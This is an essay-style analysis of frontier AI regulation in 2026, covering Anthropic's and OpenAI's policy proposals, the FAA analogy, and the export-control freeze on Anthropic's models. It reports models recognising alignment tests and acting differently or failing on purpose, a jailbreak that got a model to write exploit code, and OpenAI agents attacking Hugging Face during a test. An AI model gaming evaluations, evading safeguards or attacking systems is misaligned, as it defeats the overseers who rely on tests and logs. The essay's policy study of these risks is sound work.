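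Extrapolation is a bigger problem. If task length doubled every four months, it would grow by a factor of nearly 900,000 over the 79 months between the EU's proposal and its first high-risk duties. A one-hour task would become more than 400 years of full-time work, which is not a credible forecast. METR finds that an exponential fits its data much better than a straight line. It also points out that the early part of an S-shaped curve looks just like an exponential, so the data can't be used to predict when growth will slow. Anthropic considers such a slowdown possible but unlikely.

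The factor also measures the length of tasks, not danger. A model that can do tasks 64 times as long is not 64 times as likely to help a terrorist, and it may be no more likely at all if what the terrorist lacks is laboratory skill. A law also doesn't go out of date just because models improve. A rule that developers must test for dangerous abilities applies to weak and strong models alike, although a list of particular tests might be obsolete before the governor signs it.

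### The pacing problem

Legal scholars Gary Marchant, Braden Allenby and Joseph Herkert called this difficulty the pacing problem in *The Growing Gap Between Emerging Technologies and Legal-Ethical Oversight* (2011). Marchant saw two causes: laws assume a fairly static world, and the institutions that could update them, including legislatures, agencies and courts, have become slower. With his Treebeard comparison, Amodei repeats a complaint that long predates worries about language models.

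Lyria Bennett Moses, an Australian legal scholar, thinks the image of a race is misleading. *Recurring Dilemmas* (2007) distinguishes four ways a new technology can cause legal trouble: it can make possible conduct that needs a new rule, leave people unsure how an old rule applies, make an old rule cover too much or too little, or remove the reason for an old rule. Most laws have none of these problems. Fraud committed with an AI model is still fraud, and California could sue OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack under laws much older than either company. On this view, the useful question is which powers are missing. For frontier models, the main one is the power to stop a release, and granting it is a much smaller job for a legislature than keeping up with AI in general.

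Slow lawmaking is also a reason to avoid detailed laws. If Congress needs two years to write a statute and ten to revisit it, then the more detail it includes, the more of it will be wrong. The compute thresholds in the EU and California laws, for example, assume that danger rises with the size of a training run, but each improvement in algorithms lets a smaller run produce the same ability. Opponents of regulation can therefore accept Amodei's whole argument about speed and still conclude that Congress should do less.

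The usual reply is to write a short law and let someone else, most often an agency, fill in the details. But agencies can be slow too. The Government Accountability Office, which audits the federal government, examined 16 federal rules in 2009 and found that they had taken about four years on average. The quickest took about a year and the slowest nearly 14. An agency with a vague mandate also runs a greater risk of losing in court since 2024, when the Supreme Court stopped deferring to agencies' reasonable readings of unclear laws.

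How quickly an agency can act depends largely on whether it has to write a general rule or can decide a single case. When a manufacturer designs an aircraft with a feature that the FAA's rules do not cover, the agency can set special conditions for that design. It did so in 2007 for the lithium-ion batteries of the Boeing 787. The conditions proved inadequate. In January 2013 batteries overheated on two aircraft, and the FAA grounded the US fleet of 787s within days. An AI regulator with similar powers would make mistakes too, but it would not have to predict every danger, provided it could act on one model at a time and reverse its decisions.

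Sunset clauses make a law expire on a fixed date so that legislators have to reconsider it, but they often renew it without much thought. Many of the surveillance powers in the USA PATRIOT Act were to expire at the end of 2005, and after a short extension Congress made most of them permanent. A safety law with a sunset clause could also lapse because Congress is deadlocked when the date arrives. The annual review in Anthropic's framework avoids that risk, though a review without a deadline is easier to ignore.

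Liability law needs almost no updating, because courts ask whether a company took reasonable care, and the answer changes as companies learn what reasonable care involves. But a court ruling comes too late to undo a catastrophe. Technical standards are quicker to write than regulations, and engineers can revise them every year. A law can require developers to meet whichever standard is current. However, companies usually supply most of the engineers who write the standards, so they would be writing many of the rules they have to follow.

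None of these remedies is new, and lawmakers usually combine them. For frontier models, the pacing problem favors a statute that names the risks, creates a power to block releases, and leaves the tests to people who can change them within weeks. Such a statute would also give officials the wide discretion that Anthropic objected to in 2024. That objection may still be right, but the speed of AI makes the alternative, a detailed statute, worse.

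### Six months into "a year or two"

Amodei's window for powerful AI, counted from his June essay, runs from June 2027 to June 2028. About six months have passed, and his forecast looks better in mathematics than almost anyone expected.

Amodei's 2024 definition of powerful AI gave proving unsolved theorems as an example of its abilities. *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, an analysis published by djbinder on the forum LessWrong in early December 2026, counted 32 of the 100 most-discussed open problems in mathematics as resolved in the previous six months. That is more than from 1992 to 2025 combined, and the previous record for a single year was four. In November, a proof made with AI settled the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers.

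In the same month, as Scott Aaronson described in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (2026), Anthropic and then OpenAI released AI-written proofs that VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic relative of the P versus NP problem in theoretical computer science. The question had been open since the late 1970s. A day later, OpenAI released another AI-written proof, which settles how fast computers can multiply very large matrices. Many researchers had expected a different answer, according to Andreas Maier's *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2* (2026).

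Models have reached other forecast milestones early too. *Think Fast* measured how hard a problem a model can solve without writing out its reasoning. It predicted that the time horizon for such problems could pass 7 minutes by 2028 and estimated 30 minutes by the end of the decade. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* puts that model, which OpenAI released in September 2026, at probably 15 to 40 minutes. This also matters for safety, since reading a model's written reasoning is one of the main ways to monitor it. On OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* page, Greg Kamradt of the ARC Prize Foundation, which tests models on unfamiliar puzzles, calls the model a "meaningful step change", though praise is to be expected on a company's launch page.

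Amodei's definition covers much more than mathematics, and AI still falls short of it. Models cannot design a test that METR would use, and most code changes at Google DeepMind need human help. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) asked models to choose the better of two proposals for AI safety research. The best model agreed with experts 60 percent of the time, against an estimated 77 percent for people, and newer models did no better in a November rerun.

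Mathematics is also the field most favorable to AI, because a computer can check a proof. A série of great theorems from an AI is therefore weaker evidence of ability in biology or management than the same theorems would be from a human mathematician. But it is good evidence against the common view that models can only rearrange what people already know.

Developers' plans fit Amodei's window. OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher, not just an intern, by March 2028. Powerful AI by mid-2028 is quite possible if judgment improves with training as other abilities do, but the forecast could be wrong by many years if judgment needs a new idea. Nothing published so far settles which is true.

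Any bill the current Congress does not pass expires in January 2027. A new one introduced that month would become law in December 2027 if it moved as fast as the TAKE IT DOWN Act, and in March 2029 if it took as long as the CHIPS and Science Act. The first date falls inside Amodei's window, and the second comes nine months after it closes. In either case, an agency would still have to hire testers after the bill became law.

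## June 2026: what Anthropic proposed beyond transparency

The Advanced AI Framework, which Anthropic released with Amodei's essay, mostly describes flexible law suited to a slow legislature. Anthropic wrote the 19-page document mainly for the US federal government and says it is more confident about some parts than others. The least settled part is the power to stop a dangerous model, which was the main reason for going beyond disclosure.

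### Coverage and the four risks

The rules would apply only to developers of models that take more than 10²⁵ FLOP to train, and only if the developer earns more than $500 million a year from AI or spends more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development. The compute threshold is a tenth of California's and matches the one in the EU's AI Act. In *AI #173*, a review of the proposals, Zvi Mowshowitz reads the financial condition as the one that matters and the compute threshold as a secondary check. He worries that people will see the lower compute number and "lose their minds", and would either raise the threshold to 10²⁶ or drop it.

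A government agency would review these criteria at least once a year. Anthropic expects dangerous models to become cheaper to train, so it suggests that a threshold based on what models can do might eventually be better than one based on compute. Mowshowitz doubts that an agency would keep the thresholds up to date.

The framework covers biological weapons, offensive cyber operations, loss of control of AI systems, and automated research that could make the other three worse. Anthropic chose these risks because the harm would be severe, hard to reverse and plausible in the near term. The framework omits chemical, radiological and nuclear weapons, which California's SB 53 includes. Mowshowitz thinks these are the right four risks if a law must have only four, but he also wants a general category for dangers nobody has thought of. Such a category would give officials some of the broad discretion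 that Anthropic opposed in 2024.

### Reports, evaluators and security

Several of the duties come from the state laws. A developer would publish a safety framework, follow it, and certify every year that it had done so. The main addition is a risk report at least every six months. It would cover every model the developer offers to outsiders and any substantially riskier model it uses internally. For each of the four risks, the developer would explain how someone or something could cause harm, which safeguards reduce that risk, and how much risk remains.

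The developer could redact trade secrets and anything that would endanger security. But a member of the public should still be able to reach roughly the same conclusion about the level of risk as someone who has seen everything. Anthropic might struggle to meet this demanding standard. In October it redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative about the speed of its research.

A developer would also have to publish a system card with a new model, but only if the model is for general access and either is materially more capable than its predecessors or has weaker safeguards. Claude Mythos Preview, Amodei's main evidence that the risks had arrived, went only to selected organizations, so Anthropic's proposal would not have required a system card for it, although the next risk report would have had to cover it.

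Amodei's essay calls for companies to report safety incidents "promptly". The framework gives them 15 days, as California does, while New York and Illinois allow 72 hours. All three states also require a warning within 24 hours when someone's life is in immediate danger, but the framework does not. Unlike California, the framework counts the theft of a model's weights (the parameters that make it work) as an incident even if nobody gets hurt. Loss of control still counts only if it causes death or injury.

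Within six months of the law's enactment, each developer would have to engage at least one independent evaluator with no financial interest in the company. The evaluator would see the unredacted risk report and system cards, have access to the most capable models, and be able to question the developer. It would then publish a review saying whether the report is thorough, whether the redactions are justified, and whether it agrees about the level of risk. The evaluator would have to protect confidential information, but the developer could not otherwise stop it from publishing criticism.

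Anthropic concedes that a mature profession of such evaluators does not yet exist. It also foresees "evaluator shopping", in which companies pick whoever asks the least of them. The agency might therefore rate evaluators and assign the best ones at random in high-stakes cases, and a common industry fund might pay them. These are suggestions, so a law could follow the framework and still let each company choose and pay its own evaluator. Whoever pays, the evaluator would have no power to order changes or delay a release. (Later in 2026 some developers went further and let evaluators work inside the company.)

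The security duties cover the weights, the computers that run them, and threats from a company's own staff. A developer would regularly hire people to attack its defenses and would tell the agency what kinds of weakness they found. It would also watch for distillation attacks, in which someone trains a rival model on the answers of the developer's model without permission. Theft would undermine the rest of the scheme because a thief could remove the safeguards that made the model safe to release.

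Fines would grow with repeated violations and with the company's worldwide revenue, though Anthropic suggests no percentage. For a developer with $10 billion in annual revenue, a 1 percent fine, for example, would be $100 million, while California's current maximum is $1 million.

The second half of the framework recommends ways to make attacks harder and recovery easier, such as screening DNA orders, stockpiling respirators and replacing old software in critical infrastructure.

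### The options for blocking a model

Anthropic writes that there should "ultimately" be a way to block or deter the deployment of models that pose significant catastrophic risks. It then offers a set of options. An agency would read the published documents and look for one of four violations:

- the developer has not completed or published a required report or evaluation
- the evaluator was not independent enough or not qualified
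- the evaluator did not have enough time or access
- the developer's own assessment, or the evaluator's, found that the models "as deployed" pose a significant risk of catastrophe, even with their safeguards.

The agency could then seek a fine, or a ban on deploying further covered models until the developer fixes the problem. In extreme cases it could seek limits on the use of models already on the market.

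To prevent abuse, a legislature could require the agency to go to court for any of these remedies, with a faster route for imminent catastrophes. It could also let the agency act only on the four violations, not on its own view of the risk. Other safeguards could require equal treatment of equally capable models and give developers a quick appeal. Anthropic says legislators can choose among and combine all of these options, and on its launch page it adds that they could start with a lighter approach and strengthen it later.

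Mowshowitz asks what would count as an imminent risk, which the framework does not define. The question became practical within days, when the Trump administration acted against Anthropic's newest models. Vague wording matters more in an emergency provision than elsewhere because it determines when the government can act first and argue in court afterwards.

### One risky model, two developers

An invented example shows how the parts would fit together. Alder is an AI company with $10 billion in yearly revenue. It trains a model with 200 billion parameters on 25 trillion tokens, which are words or pieces of words. A common rule of thumb puts training compute at six operations per parameter per token:

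6 × (2 × 10¹¹) × (2.5 × 10¹³) = 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP

Alder is over both thresholds, so the rules apply.

Suppose Congress has passed the law and the first six months are over. In March, Alder tests its model and finds that, without safeguards, it gives a trained biologist useful help in making a dangerous virus. Alder adds classifiers that block such requests, judges the remaining risk acceptable, and releases the model with a system card. The framework doesn't require Alder to wait for anyone's approval.

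Alder publishes its next risk report in June. The evaluator studies the unredacted version, spends several weeks trying to get past the classifiers, and often succeeds. In August it publishes a review concluding that the model, as deployed, poses a significant risk of catastrophe. That is one of the four violations, so the agency can act.

If the legislature chose the court option, the agency sues. It asks the judge to make Alder restrict the model's use and to bar the company from deploying new covered models until its safeguards improve. If the danger is imminent, temporary restrictions might apply immediately and lapse if the court does not uphold them. By then, people have been using the model for about five months.

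The result depends heavily on the evaluator. Suppose the evaluator had found the risk acceptable, but the agency's own biologists thought the model was extremely dangerous. If the legislature had limited the agency to the four violations, the agency could not act on their opinion. It would have to show that the evaluator was unqualified, had a conflict of interest, or lacked time or access.

Birch, a smaller hypothetical company, trains an identical model. It earns $200 million a year from AI and spends $600 million on research, so none of the duties apply to it. It can easily afford the training run, which costs about $52 million at $2.50 an hour for a chip that does 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second.

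Anthropic's financial thresholds protect small companies from expensive paperwork, and for now the most dangerous models probably come from the biggest spenders. But a virus designed with help from a small company's model would be just as dangerous. If training keeps getting cheaper, there will be more companies like Birch, and the yearly review of the thresholds will matter a great deal.

### "Blocked or reversed"

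Amodei writes that the release of models that fail high safety standards "should be blocked or reversed as a threat to public safety". The example shows that Anthropic's framework is much weaker.

Amodei's essay and Anthropic's framework differ most on the timing of outside evaluation. Amodei calls for mandatory testing by a qualified third party, and near the end of the essay he lists "pre-release testing of models" among the policies with wide appeal. The framework requires the developer to test, but it does not require the outside evaluator to finish, or even start, before the model is released. The evaluator reviews the latest risk report, which may be months old when a new model comes out. A legislature could require an outside evaluation before each release, but Anthropic does not ask for that.

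Partly for this reason, the framework is better at punishing a bad release than at preventing it. The ban on deployment applies to "further" models, so it would usually block the developer's next model while the one that raised concern stayed on sale. Only the remedy for extreme cases applies to a model already in use. Even that would do little if the developer had published the model's weights, since nobody can recall every downloaded copy.

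The essay and the framework also differ on who decides whether a model's risks are unacceptable. Amodei wants the government to be able to act if a model presents unacceptable risks "in light of third-party assessment", which suggests that officials would read the assessment and decide for themselves. The framework limits officials' discretion by requiring that someone else find the risk before they can act. This protects companies from a hostile administration, which was a reasonable worry for Anthropic in June. But it also lets a lenient evaluator overrule the government's own experts and gives a developer a reason to word its own assessment cautiously.

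Anthropic may not have fully thought this limit through. It writes that a government agency would ideally do the evaluations itself and might one day replace private evaluators. If one agency both evaluates models and enforces the law, the limit would barely constrain it, because the agency could write the finding it needs. A legislature would have to give the two jobs to separate bodies.

Both documents use the phrase "block or deter", and a fine can deter a release without blocking it. Anthropic also accepts starting with lighter rules, so Congress could pass a law that fits the framework but gives nobody the power to stop a release. Such a law would not address Amodei's objection to disclosure laws.

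Mowshowitz described the essay's proposal as a "prior restraint licensing regime", in which a company would need permission before releasing a model. This fairly describes the essay but not the framework, which doesn't require a license. His complaint that the proposals "entirely ignore" the use of models inside AI companies is also too strong, because risk reports must consider internal use and the security duties cover a company's whole development environment.

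He is right that the framework is weak on internal use. It does not clearly let the agency stop a developer from using a dangerous model in its own research, though an agency might argue that such a model is already "deployed", since Anthropic in places uses the word for models running only inside the company. This is a serious gap for two of the four risks, because a model that speeds up AI research does so mostly inside the company, and a model that escapes control may do so there too, as OpenAI's agents did in July when they attacked Hugging Face during a test.

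### How the FAA certifies an aircraft

Amodei's model for these proposals is the Federal Aviation Administration, which must certify an aircraft before it can fly. Under the U.S. Code's *Prohibitions and exemption*, nobody may operate a civil aircraft in air commerce without an airworthiness certificate.

The FAA's *How it Works* (2026) divides aircraft certification into seven phases. The manufacturer first briefs the agency on its design and applies for certificates. The FAA then decides which rules the design must meet and adds special conditions for features the rules do not cover. Next, the manufacturer writes a plan for each rule, stating whether it will prove compliance by test, analysis, inspection or simulation, and the FAA checks the plan. The agency audits the factory. In the test phase, it inspects prototypes and oversees flight tests, and the manufacturer fixes any problems.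 If the design passes, the FAA issues a type certificate. In the last phase, it decides whether the factory can reliably build copies. Each finished aircraft then needs its own airworthiness certificate.

Under the U.S. Code, the head of the FAA decides, personally or through staff, whether the design meets minimum standards. The FAA can also run or require any test it considers necessary for safety.

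In practice the FAA delegates much of the checking to the manufacturers' own employees, and this has gone badly wrong. Two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. Boeing had added software that could push the nose down without a command from the pilots, and FAA staff had not fully understood what it could do. A law Congress passed in 2020 requires manufacturers of large airliners to tell the FAA about any system that can change the flight path without the crew's command, with fines of up to $1 million for each knowing violation. For two years after leaving the FAA, inspectors and certification engineers may not represent a manufacturer to the agency if they oversaw its work. Even with decades of experience, the FAA depends on companies to be honest with it, and an AI regulator would depend on them more.

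Parts of the analogy work well. Frontier models, like airliners, come from a handful of companies with far more expertise than their customers. AI is simpler in one way. Every copy of a model is identical, so nobody needs to inspect a factory.

The analogy fails on measurement. The FAA's guidance treats a catastrophic failure of an aircraft system as acceptable only if it is extremely unlikely, about one in a billion per hour of flight. No manufacturer flies a prototype for a billion hours. Engineers work out the figure from the parts. If a system has two independent components, and each fails about once in 100,000 hours, the chance that both fail in the same hour is

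10⁻⁵ × 10⁻⁵ = 10⁻¹⁰

or one in ten billion. (The 737 MAX software relied on a single sensor, so it had no such protection.) Nobody can do this calculation for an AI model. Its billions of parameters are not components with known failure rates, and engineers cannot yet work out from them how the model will behave.

The FAA also oversees prototypes before the public has access to them, while Anthropic's framework mostly leaves oversight of a model in development to its developer. Overall, the framework is closer to how company accounts are regulated than to how aircraft are certified. A listed company publishes its accounts and pays an outside auditor to check them, and the Securities and Exchange Commission can go to court if they are missing or false. That system does a lot of good, but it does not approve a company's products before they go on sale.

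### OpenAI's blueprint

Eight days before Amodei's essay, OpenAI published *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), which calls for many of the same measures as Anthropic's proposal, including published safety frameworks, yearly audits, incident reports, whistleblower protections and security for model weights. It gives more attention than Anthropic does to recursive self-improvement, which it describes as potentially the most consequential safety issue of the coming decade. In *OpenAI Offers A New Policy Blueprint*, Mowshowitz wrote that the proposal "exceeds expectations a lot".

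OpenAI wants the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government body that tests frontier models, to evaluate the most capable models before their public release. Leading developers already submit to such tests voluntarily, and a White House order in early June also relied on voluntary testing. Under OpenAI's plan, the tests would become mandatory once CAISI had the staff and equipment. CAISI could recommend safeguards but could not approve or block a release. The developer would decide whether to release the model, and would publish the findings and its response. If CAISI missed its deadline, even for lack of staff, the developer could release the model without penalty.

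OpenAI later argued that CAISI could help shift safety "toward preventing harm before it occurs" and away from relying mainly on accountability afterwards. Early warnings may well prevent some harm, because few companies would want to release a model that the government had just called dangerous, though a determined company still could.

| | FAA certification | Anthropic's framework | OpenAI's blueprint |
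|---|---|---|---|
| Outside check before release | Yes, by the FAA | Not required | Yes, by CAISI, once it is ready |
| Power to stop a release | The FAA withholds a certificate | Optional, perhaps only through a court | None |
| If the government does nothing | The aircraft cannot fly | The model stays available | The developer can release the model |
| Effect on state law | Not comparable | States keep their laws unless a federal law is at least as strong | Federal law replaces state laws on the same risks |

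OpenAI's plan would have the government evaluate a model early but give it no power to act, while Anthropic's would let the government act, but perhaps months after the release. A law that combined OpenAI's early evaluation with Anthropic's enforcement would be much closer to the FAA's approach, and to what Amodei's essay describes, than either plan is.

They also disagree about preemption, the power of Congress to override state laws. OpenAI wants a single national regime for frontier safety, with states still able to regulate subjects such as child protection and the environment. Anthropic opposes any preemption until Congress passes a law at least as strong as Anthropic's framework. Even then, states would give up only the specific functions that the federal government takes over, and a company that obeyed the federal law could still face claims under state law.

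Anthropic's position is the safer one for the public, but it would let a federal law that matches the framework, with its 15-day deadline for incident reports, override the 72-hour deadlines in New York and Illinois. Anthropic objected to a 72-hour deadline in California in 2024. A better condition would require a federal law to be at least as strong, on every duty, as the state laws it replaces.

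### Tests that do not exist yet

Sixteen days after OpenAI published its blueprint, the Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank, published a detailed critique by Fatima Faisal Khan, *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*. Khan (2026) argues that the blueprint's duties have to be carried out in sequence and that the early steps are missing. There is no agreed way to measure recursive self-improvement or loss of control. OpenAI never defines "severe risk", though several of its rules depend on the term. Hardly anyone is qualified to carry out the audits.

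Agreeing on definitions alone can take years. In 2022 Congress required operators of critical infrastructure to report serious cyber incidents, and four years later, Khan notes, officials had still not settled which incidents count. Khan worries most that Congress will override the state laws before the new tests are ready. Overriding them could take a single vote, while CAISI would need years to develop the tests, leaving no working rules in between.

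Khan planned to take up Anthropic's framework next, and most of the critique also applies to it. The framework depends on the same missing tests and evaluators, and allows only six months to find them. It would preempt less state law, so the risk of a regulatory gap is smaller. But it still ties preemption to Congress enacting a strong law, when preemption could wait until the new system is working.

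Anthropic does answer two of Khan's objections. Khan complains that under OpenAI's plan a developer decides what to redact and no one checks. Under Anthropic's plan, the evaluator would see the full report and comment on the redactions. Khan also points out that an evaluator who cannot withhold permission is not really a gate. Anthropic pairs its evaluations with possible penalties for a dangerous model.

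Khan's best suggestion, which applies to both companies, is for the government to test frontier models itself. Private assessors make sense when there are too many products for officials to examine, but Khan counts only about five frontier developers. The government could probably test their models sooner, without relying on evaluators who depend on the companies for income, but it would need to pay enough to compete with those companies for staff. Khan estimates that a draft House bill would give CAISI about $100 million a year and expects salaries to be a bigger problem than computing costs. If CAISI missed a deadline, Khan would prefer a short extension over automatic permission.

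Better tests would also need independent authors. Khan warns that whoever defines the measure of recursive self-improvement also defines what counts as dangerous. OpenAI would have CAISI develop the measure with the companies, using figures the companies supply. The companies have most of the expertise, so CAISI could hardly do this without them. Khan proposes publishing the methods, having outsiders validate them, and leaving the final text to the public body.

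### Can a test justify a ban?

Ion Stoica, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, thinks governments rely too much on testing AI models before release. In *We don’t imprison humans preemptively based on the capability to commit crime*, published two weeks before Amodei's essay, Stoica (2026) argues that testers cannot foresee every task, tool and setting involved in a model's later use, and that some of the tools will not exist until after the test. He wants independent experts to assess models continuously in real use and the law to punish harmful acts, as it does with people. Stoica has an interest here because he is executive chairman of Arena, a company that ranks AI models using feedback from users.

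Stoica's point about foresight is correct, but his comparison with people is weak. Most people who want to commit a massacre lack the means, and governments restrict access to explosives and some pathogens in advance. A person also cannot be copied a million times overnight. Stoica accepts tests before release as a baseline, so he differs from Amodei mainly in emphasis. Anthropic's six-monthly reports on models "as deployed" already provide some of what he wants.

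Statistics support his doubts about a clean test result. Suppose testers try 1,000 times to get dangerous help from a model and fail every time. They can then be 95 percent confident only that the true success rate is below about 3 in 1,000, because a model with that rate would pass all 1,000 trials about 5 percent of the time:

(1 − 0.003)¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05

If people later made 100,000 attempts, as many as 300 could succeed, even if real attackers are no more inventive than the testers.

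A failed safety test is much stronger evidence than a passed one. Mythos Preview took over a simulated company network, which proved that it could, whatever later tests might find. Tests can therefore support a rule that lets the government stop a model after someone has shown it to be dangerous. They provide much weaker support for a rule that requires developers to prove a model safe first, as the FAA requires for aircraft. Anthropic's framework, though weak, requires a finding of danger, which tests can provide.

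Still, a court would need to know more than what the model can do. Under the framework, the evaluator has to judge the danger that remains with safeguards in place, and that varies with the risk:

- For cyber attacks, the tests are realistic and quick, and evaluators can also try to break the safeguards. The hard part is deciding how much harm would follow, since defenders use the same models.
- For biological weapons, evaluators can ask questions and study how well novices do in a laboratory, but no one can ethically test the whole process.
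- For automated research, a developer can measure how much faster its work goes, but nobody has established what speed is dangerous.
- For loss of control, evaluators need to know what a model would choose to do when it has the chance, which is the hardest thing to learn from a test.

A careful agency could begin with a blocking rule for cyber and biological risks and require only reports on the other two until the tests improve. The blocking rule would then not cover loss of control, which many researchers consider the worst danger, but a ban based on a poor test would probably fail its first court challenge.

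### Models that suspect a test

Unlike an aircraft tested by the FAA, a model being tested for loss of control may detect the test and behave differently. Mowshowitz describes research in which Google's Gemini acted ethically when it interpreted a situation as a test of its ethics, and less so when it interpreted the situation as a game or role-play without consequences. A model can also behave badly in a test because it assumes that nothing is real.

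The problem has grown as models have improved. In January, Amodei reported that Claude Sonnet 4.5 could sometimes recognize a test. According to the UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), by December a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered in 96 percent of cases that it might be in an alignment evaluation, which tests whether a model behaves as its developers intend. This does not show that the model was deceiving evaluators, and it may have behaved the same way regardless. But when a model suspects a test so often, evaluators who see good behavior cannot easily tell how it would act without that suspicion.

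Tests of ability are less affected because a model cannot fake a successful attack, but it could fail on purpose. An evaluator can reduce that risk by training the model on similar tasks to bring out its full ability. This training requires deeper access than a few weeks of ordinary use provides.

Car regulators have faced a similar problem. Volkswagen programmed millions of diesel cars to detect official emissions tests, partly from the position of the steering wheel, and to run cleanly only during them. Researchers found the discrepancy by measuring exhaust on ordinary roads, and US regulators made it public in September 2015. Volkswagen's engineers cheated deliberately, while a model may learn to recognize tests without anyone intending it, but evaluators similarly need to compare a model's behavior in tests with its behavior in real work.

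The most capable models do much of their real work inside the company that developed them, often before release. The best evidence about loss of control may therefore be the company's own logs of what its agents did when nothing indicated they were being tested. Anthropic's framework would give the public a summary of internal risks twice a year and let evaluators ask questions, but it does not mention any right for the agency to see those logs.

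## June 2026: the executive branch acts within days

Amodei's essay is mostly about how slowly Congress acts, but presidents and agencies can sometimes act without it. On 2 June 2026, eight days before the essay appeared, President Trump signed an executive order inviting developers to share frontier models with the government before release. On 12 June, two days after the essay, the Commerce Department restricted Anthropic's two newest models so severely that the company shut them down worldwide that evening.

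### Executive Order 14409

Trump postponed an earlier version of the order in May, saying he did not want to threaten America's lead over China, according to Axios' *The hidden risk of Trump's Anthropic crackdown* (2026). That draft would have given the government 90 days with a new model. The version he signed allows up to 30, as Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models* reported.

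Much of the official text, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), is about defending computer systems. Agencies had 30 days to set up a clearinghouse to coordinate how government and industry search for software flaws and distribute patches. They also had to help operators such as rural hospitals and community banks get better security tools.

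Section 3, on frontier models, gave officials until 1 August to develop classified tests of models' hacking abilities and to set a threshold above which a model counts as a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), an intelligence agency, decides which models cross that threshold. A developer that chooses to take part can ask whether a model in development is covered, give the government access to it, and help officials pick the "trusted partners" that will get it early. The 30 days come before release to those partners, so the public might wait longer. The section states that it does not authorize any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement".

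Amodei wrote that he was grateful to see the order "move incrementally towards a greater role for government in AI". He did not explain why he considered the step incremental, but the order clearly differs from his own proposal. Its tests cover only cyber attacks, one of his four risks. Developers can decline to take part, and the government gets no power to stop a release, whatever the tests find. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), written for members of Congress, adds that the order relies on existing budgets and leaves officials to define "covered frontier model".

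Some lawyers doubted that the system would stay voluntary. Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026) warned that companies could come to feel obliged to accept the review periods and lists of trusted partners. WSGR Data Advisor (2026), a law firm's blog, pointed out that a developer could do little to challenge a designation based on classified tests. Ten days after Trump signed the order, the government gave companies a strong reason to cooperate.

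### The letter of 12 June

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, two versions of the same model, on 9 June. Fable 5, the public version, had safeguards that blocked most requests related to hacking. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to selected organizations working on cyber defense. Agencies within the Commerce Department had tested Fable and approved it for launch days earlier, according to people quoted in *Anthropic scrambles after Trump administration freezes its top AI models* (2026), a Financial Times report published in The Irish Times.

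Researchers at Amazon then found a jailbreak, a way around a model's safeguards. They got Fable to identify several software vulnerabilities and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. Amazon told Anthropic first, and on 12 June Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, discussed the findings with US officials. Amazon has invested $13 billion in Anthropic, so it had little obvious reason to exaggerate the danger.

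The two sides disagree about what happened next. David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, said the administration asked Amodei to fix the problem or withdraw the model and that Amodei refused, according to Fortune's *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (2026). A senior official told Politico that the controls were "a last resort after begging them for hours to work with us", as quoted in IAPP's *The global implications of the White House’s export controls on Anthropic*. In Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026), a source at the company says a 1 p.m. call gave Anthropic 90 minutes to take both models down because of a national security threat, with no details. Both accounts could be largely true. Anthropic probably knew the dispute was about the jailbreak, but it says it received only verbal evidence.

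The formal letter, signed by Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, arrived at 5:21 p.m. It required Anthropic, until further notice, to get a license before letting any foreigner anywhere use either model. The letter cited the legal basis for the requirement but did not explain why it was necessary, according to News Times' *Lutnick's Letter to Anthropic Warned of Curbs on Top AI Models* (2026), a reprint of a Bloomberg report. It also threatened criminal charges, as PYMNTS's *Commerce Department Threatened Anthropic With Criminal Charges Over AI Models* reported. Americans could still legally use the models, but Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality immediately, so it cut off everyone.

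Semafor's *White House’s export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* reported a second motive, fear of Chinese access to Mythos. That fear would help explain why the letter covered a model the public could not use, and why officials turned to export law.

### An unusual use of export law

Export law lets the Commerce Department require a license before a company sends sensitive civilian technology abroad. The department can impose this requirement on a single company through a private notice called an "is informed" letter. It has done so fairly regularly for chips and chipmaking equipment going to particular Chinese customers, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"*. Sharing controlled technology with a foreigner inside the United States also counts as an export, so the letter applied to Anthropic's foreign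 staff.

Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), the most detailed legal analysis, identifies two provisions as the legal basis for the letter. Section 4817(b)(1) of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 allows interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. Section 744.22(b) of the Export Administration Regulations allows a license requirement when an item poses an unacceptable risk of reaching military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia.

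Neither fits a chatbot well. The statute defines technology as information necessary to develop, produce or use some other item, and the letter did not name one. Anthropic's customers also never receive the model; they send it requests over the internet, and it stays on the servers that run it. In 2009, 2011 and 2014 the department had advised companies that remote access to software is not an export. A bill in Congress, the Remote Access Security Act, would give the department the authority it assumed it already had when it sent the letter. The regulation also concerns military intelligence in particular countries, while the letter covered every foreigner in the world. A customer with employees in Canada sued to have the order overturned, arguing in part that it exceeded the department's powers.

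The letter did not contradict the text of the executive order, because the order's ban on mandatory licensing limits only what Section 3 authorizes, and another section preserves agencies' existing powers. But if a developer took the order on 2 June to mean that it would not need a license, that was no longer true by 12 June.

### How dangerous was the jailbreak?

Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) called the jailbreak narrow. As the company understood it, someone had asked the model to read a particular program and fix any flaws, which is ordinary defensive work. Anthropic warned that if the government recalled every model with this kind of weakness, no developer could release anything.

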